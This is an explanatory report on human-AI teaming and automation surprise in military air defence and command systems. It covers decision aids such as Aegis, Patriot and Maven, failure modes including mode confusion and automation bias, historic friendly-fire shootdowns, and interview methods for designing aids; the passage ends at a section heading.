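# Human-AI Teaming and Automation Surprise in Military Command Systems

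## Decision aids in command posts and the terms for how they fail

Command and control (C2) means directing military forces by understanding the situation, deciding what to do, giving orders and tracking what happens. Commanders and their staffs do much of this work in command posts, which may be compartments on warships, shelters on trucks or floors of headquarters buildings. They increasingly use decision aids, software that filters, interprets, recommends or drafts for a person who keeps the authority to decide. Researchers call this combination of person and software human-AI teaming. One way it fails is automation surprise, in which the software does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something expected, and the operator cannot immediately explain why.

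In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of US researchers adopts an older definition of a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee discusses an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks talk of teammates may mislead users about what the software can do and prefers words like "supertools". It keeps the term "team" because people and AI systems can depend on each other in a way that a soldier and a map do not, but it rejects the idea that they have equal authority or responsibility. Both sides want the person in charge, so they disagree mostly about what the term will lead users to expect.

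### From a radar return to an order

In a large headquarters, the commander's staff is divided by subject. Intelligence officers study the enemy, operations officers run the current fight, planners work on the next one, and others handle supply or "fires", which covers artillery, missiles and air strikes. An air defence post is smaller. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and a typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The crew in the control station takes orders from a tactical director at the battalion above. An operator is anyone in either setting who works directly with a decision aid, from the console crew to the staff planner.

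An unidentified aircraft flying towards a defended airfield first appears in the command post as a track. Software joins the returns from successive radar sweeps into a moving symbol with a number, position, speed and altitude. On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's main air defence system, the software also merges data from several sensors into a single track file, as Watermolen describes in *The shield of the fleet* (2025).

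Next, someone has to identify the aircraft. They check whether it answers the electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, whether it matches a flight plan, and whether it is climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, or descending towards the airfield. They then give it a label such as friend, unknown or hostile. Crews have made fatal mistakes at this step. The USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

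Next, the rules of engagement, which tell a unit when it may use force, have to make the aircraft a valid target, and someone with the authority to permit an engagement has to approve it. That person is often not in the room. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the Air Force holds the engagement authority for any Patriot shot, so an Army crew that believes it is watching an attacker has to ask permission. Finally, the crew receives an order to radio a warning, send fighters to look, keep watching, or shoot. If the order is to shoot, an operator picks the weapon, software calculates the timing and the interception point, and the crew follows the result. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight.

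With Aegis, this chain takes seconds. A ground headquarters planning an attack does related work over hours or days, using a procedure the US Army calls the military decision-making process. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes its seven steps, from receipt of the mission to the issue of orders.

### Three kinds of aid

Software has done part of this work since the late 1950s, when the American air defence network SAGE began turning reports from scattered radars into tracks and showing operators which defences were within range (CNAS, 2021). Aegis went to sea in 1983, and Patriot reached the Army in January 1984. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists 28 air defence systems and describes their automated features. At least sixty states had operated these systems by 2021. The Pentagon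 founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Language models reached its classified networks after the software company Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2024.

The oldest kind of aid is rule-based weapon control, in which people set conditions in advance and the software acts when a track meets them. Aegis operators set these conditions with "doctrine statements", which the Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes as defining automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A hypothetical statement might apply to every track that approaches from the north above a certain speed without answering the query used to identify friendly aircraft.

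In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, once asked a contractor's engineer about the origin of the automatic mode's logic and learned that it came from Safeguard. That system was built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly anything on the radar was a legitimate target. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" there, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases, and complains that automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement. The Army's first guidance was not to use automatic mode, but this later changed because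 ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step.

A second kind of aid fuses data and recommends targets. The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which became widely known during the 2026 war with Iran. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from example images, find possible targets in drone or satellite video and mark them with yellow boxes. The user selects a target, sees a ranked list of aircraft or weapons that could strike it, compares them by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. Because no one specified the conditions under which a box appears, an operator who doubts one can't look up the rule behind it.

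All US combatant commands now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Marine Corps opened it to every command in the service in October 2026, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). The best-known figure for its benefits comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. CSIS also states that the system can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement because people validate the AI's labels, but it gives no measurement of how often they catch a wrong one.

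The third kind is the assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. Some are part of Maven, where analysts can ask questions about documents or request possible courses of action. Others are for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for such tools, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In August it added a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026). The Army is also experimenting with COA-GPT, which drafts and compares courses of action. Staff direct it partly by sketching on a shared map, and researchers took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI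 collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026).

A watch officer tracking the unidentified aircraft might type "what do we know about this track?" and get back a fluent paragraph. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) worry about how easy this is. Engineers can test the scope of a narrow tool, such as one that computes what a sniper can see from a given spot. An all-purpose assistant that identifies units, analyses intelligence and drafts plans has no obvious limit to its scope, and its conversational manner encourages people to use it for tasks nobody has validated it for. The three kinds can also appear together. One Maven screen can hold a fused track, a computer-vision label and a language model's summary, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

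### One aircraft, several ways to fail

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into these three levels. At the first level, the operator sees the aircraft's track, its altitude and the missing reply to the friendly-aircraft query. At the second, the operator understands that a steady climb along an airline route, soon after a scheduled departure, probably means an airliner with a broken transponder. At the third, the operator expects the aircraft to turn at the next waypoint and knows that, if it does not, three minutes remain before it could attack the airfield. An operator with all the data can still misinterpret it, or interpret it correctly but project the aircraft's position too late. People can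 also lose situation awareness when no computer is involved, for example through fatigue or a bad radio link.

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to an input or event, so the same input can produce different behaviour in different modes. Patriot, for example, waits for authorisation to engage a hostile track in one mode and launches against the same track in the other. Many modes are harder to see. A doctrine statement that someone activated on the previous watch changes what happens to the next track, as does a display filter that hides slow aircraft. A chat assistant that answers from live tracks in one setting and from yesterday's reports in another also has modes, even if its designers don't call them that.

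Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode the system is in or what that mode does. Suppose the tactical director thinks the battery is in semi-automatic mode and orders its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The battery is actually in automatic mode and an unidentified aircraft has been labeled hostile, so the battery fires a missile. Hawley describes a very similar order and misunderstanding before the loss of a US Navy F-18 in 2003.

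The director experiences automation surprise in the seconds after the launch. Mode confusion caused it here, but either can occur without the other. Had there been no hostile track on the screen, the director could have held the false belief about the mode for the whole shift without consequence or surprise. An operator who knows exactly which mode the system is in can still be surprised when an aircraft's label changes from unknown to hostile without anyone's input. The software may, for example, have merged the aircraft's track with that of a second aircraft.

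Automation bias is reliance on an automated cue instead of one's own checking. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice, such as recommending an engagement because the label reads hostile, without looking at the altitude figure beside it, which shows a steady climb. It can also lead an operator to miss what the system did not flag. If the aircraft turns and begins to dive but no alert sounds, the operator assumes from the silence that all is well.

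Automation surprise and automation bias are easy to confuse because both involve a person relying on a machine that fails. An operator who checks every label against altitude, route and flight plan is not biased, but will be more puzzled than anyone when a label suddenly changes to hostile, since the other data give no reason for the change. A biased operator may notice nothing unusual. That operator expects a hostile aircraft, accepts the hostile label without checking it, and completes the engagement as planned, so the mistake is discovered only when someone finds the wreckage. An investigator who asks crews only what puzzled them will therefore miss cases in which an operator accepted a wrong label without checking it.

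The out-of-the-loop problem builds up more slowly. People who only monitor an automated task become slower and worse at noticing trouble and taking over. Suppose the software has correctly classified two hundred aircraft since morning without the operator intervening, and the next one needs human judgement. The operator may well distrust the software's label, which distinguishes this case from automation bias, but the three minutes run out while the operator is still working out where the aircraft came from and who has tried to contact it. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general, Michael Vane, described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

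### What "a human makes the decision" leaves open

Official descriptions of these systems emphasize human authority. The Department of War's (the newer name for the Department of Defense) *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", and promises that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. The standing policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy applies only to weapon systems, so software that only makes recommendations may fall outside it, depending on how officials classify it.

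Such statements settle who holds authority but do little to address how well that person decides. The biased operator above had full authority to withhold the recommendation and made it anyway, and the confused director personally gave the order that launched the missile. Hawley has watched a similar requirement applied for decades. Air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody clearly defined, and in Hawley's experience developers and users declared the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

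Too little time can also make the phrase meaningless. Watts and Bode describe the operator's role on the French Crotale NG missile system as a veto with a time limit, and list the system's response time as six seconds. U.S. Army leaders now say their goal for AI in command and control is human decisions at machine speed, according to the Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Whether a person can decide anything at that speed depends on how much work remains when the recommendation appears.

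The National Academies committee reports that a NATO working group tried to define what meaningful control requires. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to use that ability, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The confused director cannot predict the system's behavior. The operator who has only monitored since morning lacks enough understanding of the situation, and then enough time to act. The biased operator may meet all five conditions, since the altitude was on the screen, there were minutes to spare, and a word would have stopped the engagement. The committee's own list of conditions for a successful human-AI team covers this case better because it also requires people to develop appropriate trust in the system, which here would have meant enough doubt to read the altitude.

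## Mistaken shootdowns in air and missile defence

Anyone specifying a decision aid for air defence should start with the failures of earlier ones. Investigators have examined a few mistaken shootdowns closely enough to compare what the equipment displayed with what the crew believed. This record is lopsided because armed forces investigate engagements that hit the wrong aircraft but publish much less about near misses or about occasions when the same crews and equipment performed correctly.

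### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 GMT Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Engineers used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what its Aegis system had recorded and which buttons many of the operators had pressed, and the tapes differed greatly from the crew's recollections.

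| Time (GMT) | Recorded data on Flight 655 | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, replying with a civilian code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | Possible F-14 fighter, from a military code |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Inbound Iranian F-14; one officer calls out a possible airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Several operators recall the altitude starting to fall |
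| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | Continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 (launch) | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Recollections between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |

The F-14 label came from identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. Airliners answer it with a civilian code. The ship's identification supervisor selected the new track as the aircraft left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the supervisor's equipment accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas until someone moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query, and atmospheric conditions could have carried its reply to the ship. The supervisor saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and reported an F-14. The main Aegis computer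 never attached that code to Flight 655.

After that, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the rest of the team, was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. The coordinator used every gap on the internal voice circuit to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and was shouting by the end. The consoles of both the coordinator and the captain's air-warfare adviser would have shown a steady climb, but the adviser passed the reports on without looking and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was watching the gunboats on the large screens, which could not display altitude in real time.

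Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit the scenario they expect. Fogarty also offered simpler possible explanations. The coordinator may have swapped range and altitude when reading the console, or may have called out only ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and others may have mistaken them for altitudes. One remembered altitude, 7,800 feet, was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

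A later explanation involves a change in track numbers. The Vincennes had first reported the aircraft to other ships as track 4474, and the linked computers then adopted 4131, the number assigned by the frigate USS Sides. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about 4474 after the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet, and was correctly told that the jet was descending at 450 knots. *The Vincennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study written more than five years after the shootdown, also examines swapped track numbers as one possible cause of the confusion.

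Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. At 06:52 an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was by then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew's report after the shootdown gave the attacker's speed as 445 knots, while the timeline shows the airliner flying no faster than 385 knots before the missile hit. But the timeline contains no question from the captain about 4474, although officials deleted many entries before releasing it. Fogarty also concluded that no track crossover had occurred on the data link, because no second aircraft had shared the number 4131. The swap is therefore a plausible later theory, not a finding of the inquiry. If it happened, it was a form of mode confusion, because the same number called up a different aircraft than it had a few minutes earlier.

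The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and censured the air-warfare adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway at an unidentified aircraft that was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. Crowe argued that the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. Fogarty found no negligence and judged that the captain had acted prudently on the information received. He also wrote, however, that a captain relying only on the Aegis data might not have fired.

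Crowe and Fogarty both wanted altitude information on the large screens, and Fogarty wanted a setting that would make the IFF equipment follow a selected track. The Navy also began a research programme on decision support for such crews.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions) coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both people in the aircraft died.

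The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory factors found by the British board of inquiry. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of nearby air traffic.

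The board also blamed the crew's training. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. According to Hawley, this arrangement contributed to the next loss. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's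 own seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and doubts the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it gave the word "ready" a second meaning that depended on a setting at another post. Designers can use formal analysis of modes to search for such ambiguities before a system reaches its users.

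The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. The panel listed three shortfalls that contributed to the friendly-fire incidents. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The panel warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

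A classifier that is almost never wrong can still produce many false alarms when real targets are rare. The panel put the number of times a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions. Suppose it was three million, and the software mistook one in a million of them for a missile. With nine real missiles and three false alarms, a quarter of the alarms would be wrong. The real count was similar. Hawley notes that two of Patriot's eleven engagements as a missile defence hit friendly aircraft.

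The panel recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful because of the out-of-the-loop problem. In Hawley's view, the Army had trusted the system naively, failed to prepare crews to oversee it, and cut crew experience and training after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and says a senior member of the Army's investigating team later remarked that it "predicted everything that happened". The warning deserves more weight than a later explanation would because it was written eleven years before the event, though the account of how it proved right comes from Hawley. The Army has since added similar incidents to its training and now teaches crews to question the system's labels, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the courses.

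### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected without major injury, and another narrowly missed the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both for cruise missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles*. Business Insider, which saw the Navy's investigation before its release, reported that the cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

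Hours before USS Gettysburg fired on friendly F/A-18s, its carrier group had made its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, then spent several hours fighting off drones and missiles. The cruiser's systems for telling friend from enemy were unreliable. Its link to the shared track picture was dropping in and out, and both its own radar and that of the group's early-warning aircraft had problems, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also malfunctioning, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch took over while the jets were returning and did not know about the fault. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word of a possible mistake spread through the command while the ship could still fire.

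The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names three contributing factors. The cruiser had too few chances to train with the rest of the group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also concluded the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent given the information available, which is close to the opposite of Fogarty's verdict on the captain of the Vincennes.

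Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives equipment a larger role, describing a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the crew's missteps. The Navy's summary does not mention automation, including whether software or a person first labelled the jets as missiles and how the ship's automatic functions were set. It therefore does not support counting the Gettysburg shootdown as an automation failure.

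### The 2026 cases

During the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, according to Toropin's (2026) Associated Press report, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* describes how one of the pilots ejected, returned to flying and was shot down again about a month later, this time by a missile over Iran. These reports do not establish which weapon the Kuwaitis used, whether the jets were answering IFF queries, or what the operators saw on their screens. The Tornado shot down in 2003 was also lost over Kuwait, but the shared location does not show that the incidents had the same cause.

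On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and an American drone boat picked up its pilot. US Central Command's preliminary finding is that the jet crashed "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". According to people familiar with the incident, the other aircraft was probably also an F-16, and both were defending ships and US forces against Iranian missiles and drones (Gordon, 2026, *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*). The full investigation is still under way. The Pentagon announced at the same time that it would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", but neither term identifies the cause. The error could have begun with a pilot, a controller, a radar or a data link.

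### How the Army and Navy use similar automation

Aegis offers much the same choices as Patriot, including semi-automatic and automatic engagement. Crews on either system can also identify tracks by hand or let software identify them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the two services use these functions.

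The report finds that the Army has a "bias towards the system". Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, training favoured rote drills over judgement, and the Gulf War had given crews confidence in the system. The report adds that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Navy has a "bias towards the human". Several sailors work on identifying a track even when the software could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF might be faulty. The report cites the Vincennes shootdown as evidence that the Navy's approach can also fail.

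The comparison shows that two organisations can form very different habits around similar software. It cannot show which habit is safer, because it covers only a few accidents, from different decades and missions, and does not count correct engagements. CSET published it a month before the Gettysburg incident, so it omits that later Aegis case.

Kahn and colleagues also overstate what Aegis detected in 1988 when they write that it identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. It recorded a civilian code and a climb, but Crowe pointed out that the system could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The air-warfare adviser never looked at the altitude on the console, relying instead on trusted colleagues, which does not look much like distrust of the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on a software label in much the same way. Adding people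 to a decision therefore helps only if they check the evidence separately. Three others on the Vincennes agreed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had concluded this independently.

### Weighing the explanations

Faulty identification equipment is the most common factor in these shootdowns. The IFF replies received by the Vincennes probably came from somewhere other than the aircraft it was tracking. The Tornado's IFF did not reply at all, and the Gettysburg's was malfunctioning. In each case, the people relying on the equipment did not know about the problem. The evidence that IFF problems caused the shootdown is strongest for the Tornado, since the Ministry of Defence summary states that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. It is weaker for the Vincennes if Crowe was right that the captain would have fired on an unidentified aircraft anyway.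 In Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the original error was a false missile track, and IFF played no part. Better IFF would therefore have prevented some of these losses, but an aid also needs to show its users when the equipment that produced a label has failed or is pointing elsewhere.

The case for blaming the interface rests on the Vincennes and the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. The screens the cruiser's captain was watching did not show the most useful number. In the Patriot battalion, an order that sounded preparatory was enough to release a missile. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such problems to the gap between the people who buy and write military software and those who use it. It cites an earlier Patriot fault that made the system track missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did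 not expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart. The broad missile criteria that the Tornado matched fit this explanation well. The Gettysburg findings published so far concern the crew and the group, so they do not test it.

Military services most readily blame accidents on inadequate training, an explanation that is hard to refute because one can argue after almost any accident that more training would have helped. It is more convincing when investigators can name what was missing. The British board found that nobody had taught the Patriot crew to recognise a false alarm. The Navy was fairly specific about the Gettysburg, which had trained too little with the carrier group whose jets it had to recognise. Training explains the Vincennes shootdown less well, because the ship held the Navy's top readiness ratings, although its early deployment had made it miss two exercises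 designed for the Gulf.

Organisation explains more of what happened on the Vincennes. The captain had moved the main responsibility for air warfare to the adviser, who also had to talk to the flagship by radio. That left an inexperienced officer in the ship's usual air-warfare post, and the tactical information coordinator filled in. When another officer stood up and suggested that the contact might be an airliner, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nothing changed. The "forceful backup" that investigators found lacking on the Gettysburg was missing here too. In the Tornado case, the organisational failure was that the Army had put a battery into action before its communications equipment arrived.

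Stress is the hardest factor to establish. Fogarty wrote only that it "may have played a major role", and the medical officers arrived after the formal hearing had closed. The USS Sides, which was 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, offers a rough comparison. Two of its crew judged the same aircraft to be an Iranian airliner, and its captain decided it was no threat. But the Sides also had an easier problem, because the aircraft was not flying towards it and its crew had seen no military code. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain did not share his assessment with the Vincennes because he assumed that an Aegis ship had the better tactical picture. Stress would explain the imagined descent better than a poor display does, since the consoles showed the correct altitude. It does not explain the Tornado shootdown, where a calm crew following its training could have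 made the same decision.

These factors mostly act together. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the Tornado findings, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The table below sorts the cases by what the operators got wrong, not by why they got it wrong.

| Case | Best fit | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Loss of situation awareness: the crew believed a climbing airliner was a descending fighter. Mode confusion may have contributed through the IFF setting. | Strong for the false belief, from recorded data. Moderate for the IFF error, which Fogarty inferred from the recordings. Weak for swapped track numbers. |
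| Tornado, 2003 | Automation bias: the crew relied on a wrong missile label. Loss of situation awareness contributed. | Moderate. The British board found that training encouraged trust in the system, but the crew did try IFF and had little else to check. |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Mode confusion: the director did not realise that "ready" would release a missile. Automation surprise probably followed. | Moderate. The sequence comes from Hawley, and the Defense Science Board warned of gaps in the data. |
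| F/A-18, 2024 | Loss of situation awareness: the crew took returning jets for cruise missiles. | Strong for the misidentification. The Navy's summary identifies no automation cause. |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | None assigned | The reports establish who fired but give no cause. |
| F-16, December 2026 | None assigned | Preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" only; the investigation continues. |

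## Interviewing and observing operators to learn how they decide

Accident inquiries can establish what a crew believed when it made a mistake, but they reveal much less about how good crews get the same decision right. A designer needs to know how they do so before choosing what an aid should display or recommend. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, judgements and strategies behind skilled work.

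### What manuals and direct questions miss

Designers of a new system often start from a conventional task analysis, which lists the steps of a job and the signs that each step is complete. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, compares such a list to a recipe. A recipe gives the ingredients and steps, but a first-time cook can't learn from it what to do when an ingredient is missing or how the dish looks when it is ready. Task lists can also include steps that nobody performs and omit shortcuts that everyone needs. For the unidentified aircraft, a list might include querying it, comparing it with the flight plans, checking its altitude and assigning a label, but it would not specify how long to watch the altitude before believing that the aircraft is climbing.

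Asking experts to explain their skill often fails too, because much of it has become automatic. Klein describes nurses in an intensive care unit for very small newborns who could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it. When researchers asked how, the nurses credited experience or intuition. The researchers then asked about particular babies and worked out which cues the nurses were using, including some that no medical or nursing publication had described. The head of the unit later asked one of the researchers to teach the nurses these cues.

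General questions also tend to produce idealised answers, and some experts use the interview to explain their philosophy of the job. Designers may avoid interviews because they don't know what to ask. One team building a simulator hired a former operator of an earlier version of the equipment and never spoke to a current user, even though everyone on the team knew the equipment had changed.

### The Critical Decision Method

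The Critical Decision Method avoids general questions by asking about one real event. The interviewer looks for a non-routine incident in which the interviewee had to use skill. People handle routine cases without thinking, and in completely new situations they have little expertise to draw on. The interview then goes over the incident four times, as Klein sets out:

1. The interviewee briefly describes what happened.
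2. Together they place the events on a timeline, which exposes gaps and contradictions.
3. The interviewer returns to each decision point and asks what the person was seeing and hearing, what the goals were, how the person would have summed up the situation for someone else, and what other options were available. "What if" questions come here too: if a key feature had been different, would the decision have changed?
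4. The interviewee compares this performance with what a novice might have done, including cues the novice would have missed.

A decision point is any moment when a less experienced person might have chosen differently, even if the expert considered no alternatives. Experts often say there was no decision to make.

Probing an incident properly takes about 45 minutes to an hour and gives the analyst a detailed account that ties every cue to a particular moment. The method works best with people who have done the task themselves and who find out how their decisions turned out. Lack of feedback could be a problem in air defence, where a crew that lets an unknown aircraft pass may never learn what it was. The method works poorly for procedural tasks, such as starting an engine, because people rarely remember particular occasions.

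### From an interview to a row of requirements

The following excerpt is invented. An air defence officer is describing the unidentified aircraft, and the interviewer has just asked what the officer was looking at when the software changed the aircraft's label to hostile.

> "My assistant already wanted to ask for permission to engage. I was watching the height. You can't tell anything from one reading, so I waited for three or four sweeps, and the height went up every time. The aircraft was also on the same line as the flight that had left forty minutes earlier, and I knew another one was running late. I thought it was the late one with a dead transponder. I rang the civil controllers, who took most of a minute to answer. If it had levelled off before they picked up, I'd have stopped thinking it was an airliner and asked for fighters to take a look. New people read one height, see that it's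 low and call it an attack. Then they keep repeating the IFF query."

The officer made at least two decisions here, whether to believe the label and what to do while waiting for the controllers. The first gives this row of a decision requirements table:

| Decision | Cues | Why it is hard | Common errors | What an aid could offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft labelled hostile really attacking? | Height rising over several sweeps; same line as an earlier airliner; a late departure not yet accounted for | One reading cannot show a trend; outside confirmation takes most of a minute | Judging from a single height; repeating the IFF query instead of checking other evidence | Recent height history beside the label; late departures that could match the track; the reason for the last label change |

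The officer supplied the first four columns, and the analyst proposed the last. The officer never mentioned the reason for the label change, probably because the console did not show it. Klein recommends adding useful cues that operators lacked at the time, because operators interviewed about existing equipment will not mention them.

A row like this is more useful to a developer than an instruction to "display altitude". The Vincennes displayed altitude, but as a four-digit number on a side screen, among other figures such as speed and heading. By some estimates that Klein cites, an operator had to stare at it for five to ten seconds to see whether it was rising or falling. Developers can test a requirement to show the altitude history by timing how long operators take to notice a climb.

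An analyst builds the whole table by mapping the job, marking the decision points in each incident, grouping similar ones, picking the most important and working out the cues and strategies behind them. A decision found in one officer's story is tentative until it also appears in other people's incidents. Whether the software or the operator should then do the checking is a separate design question.

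### Two studies of Aegis crews

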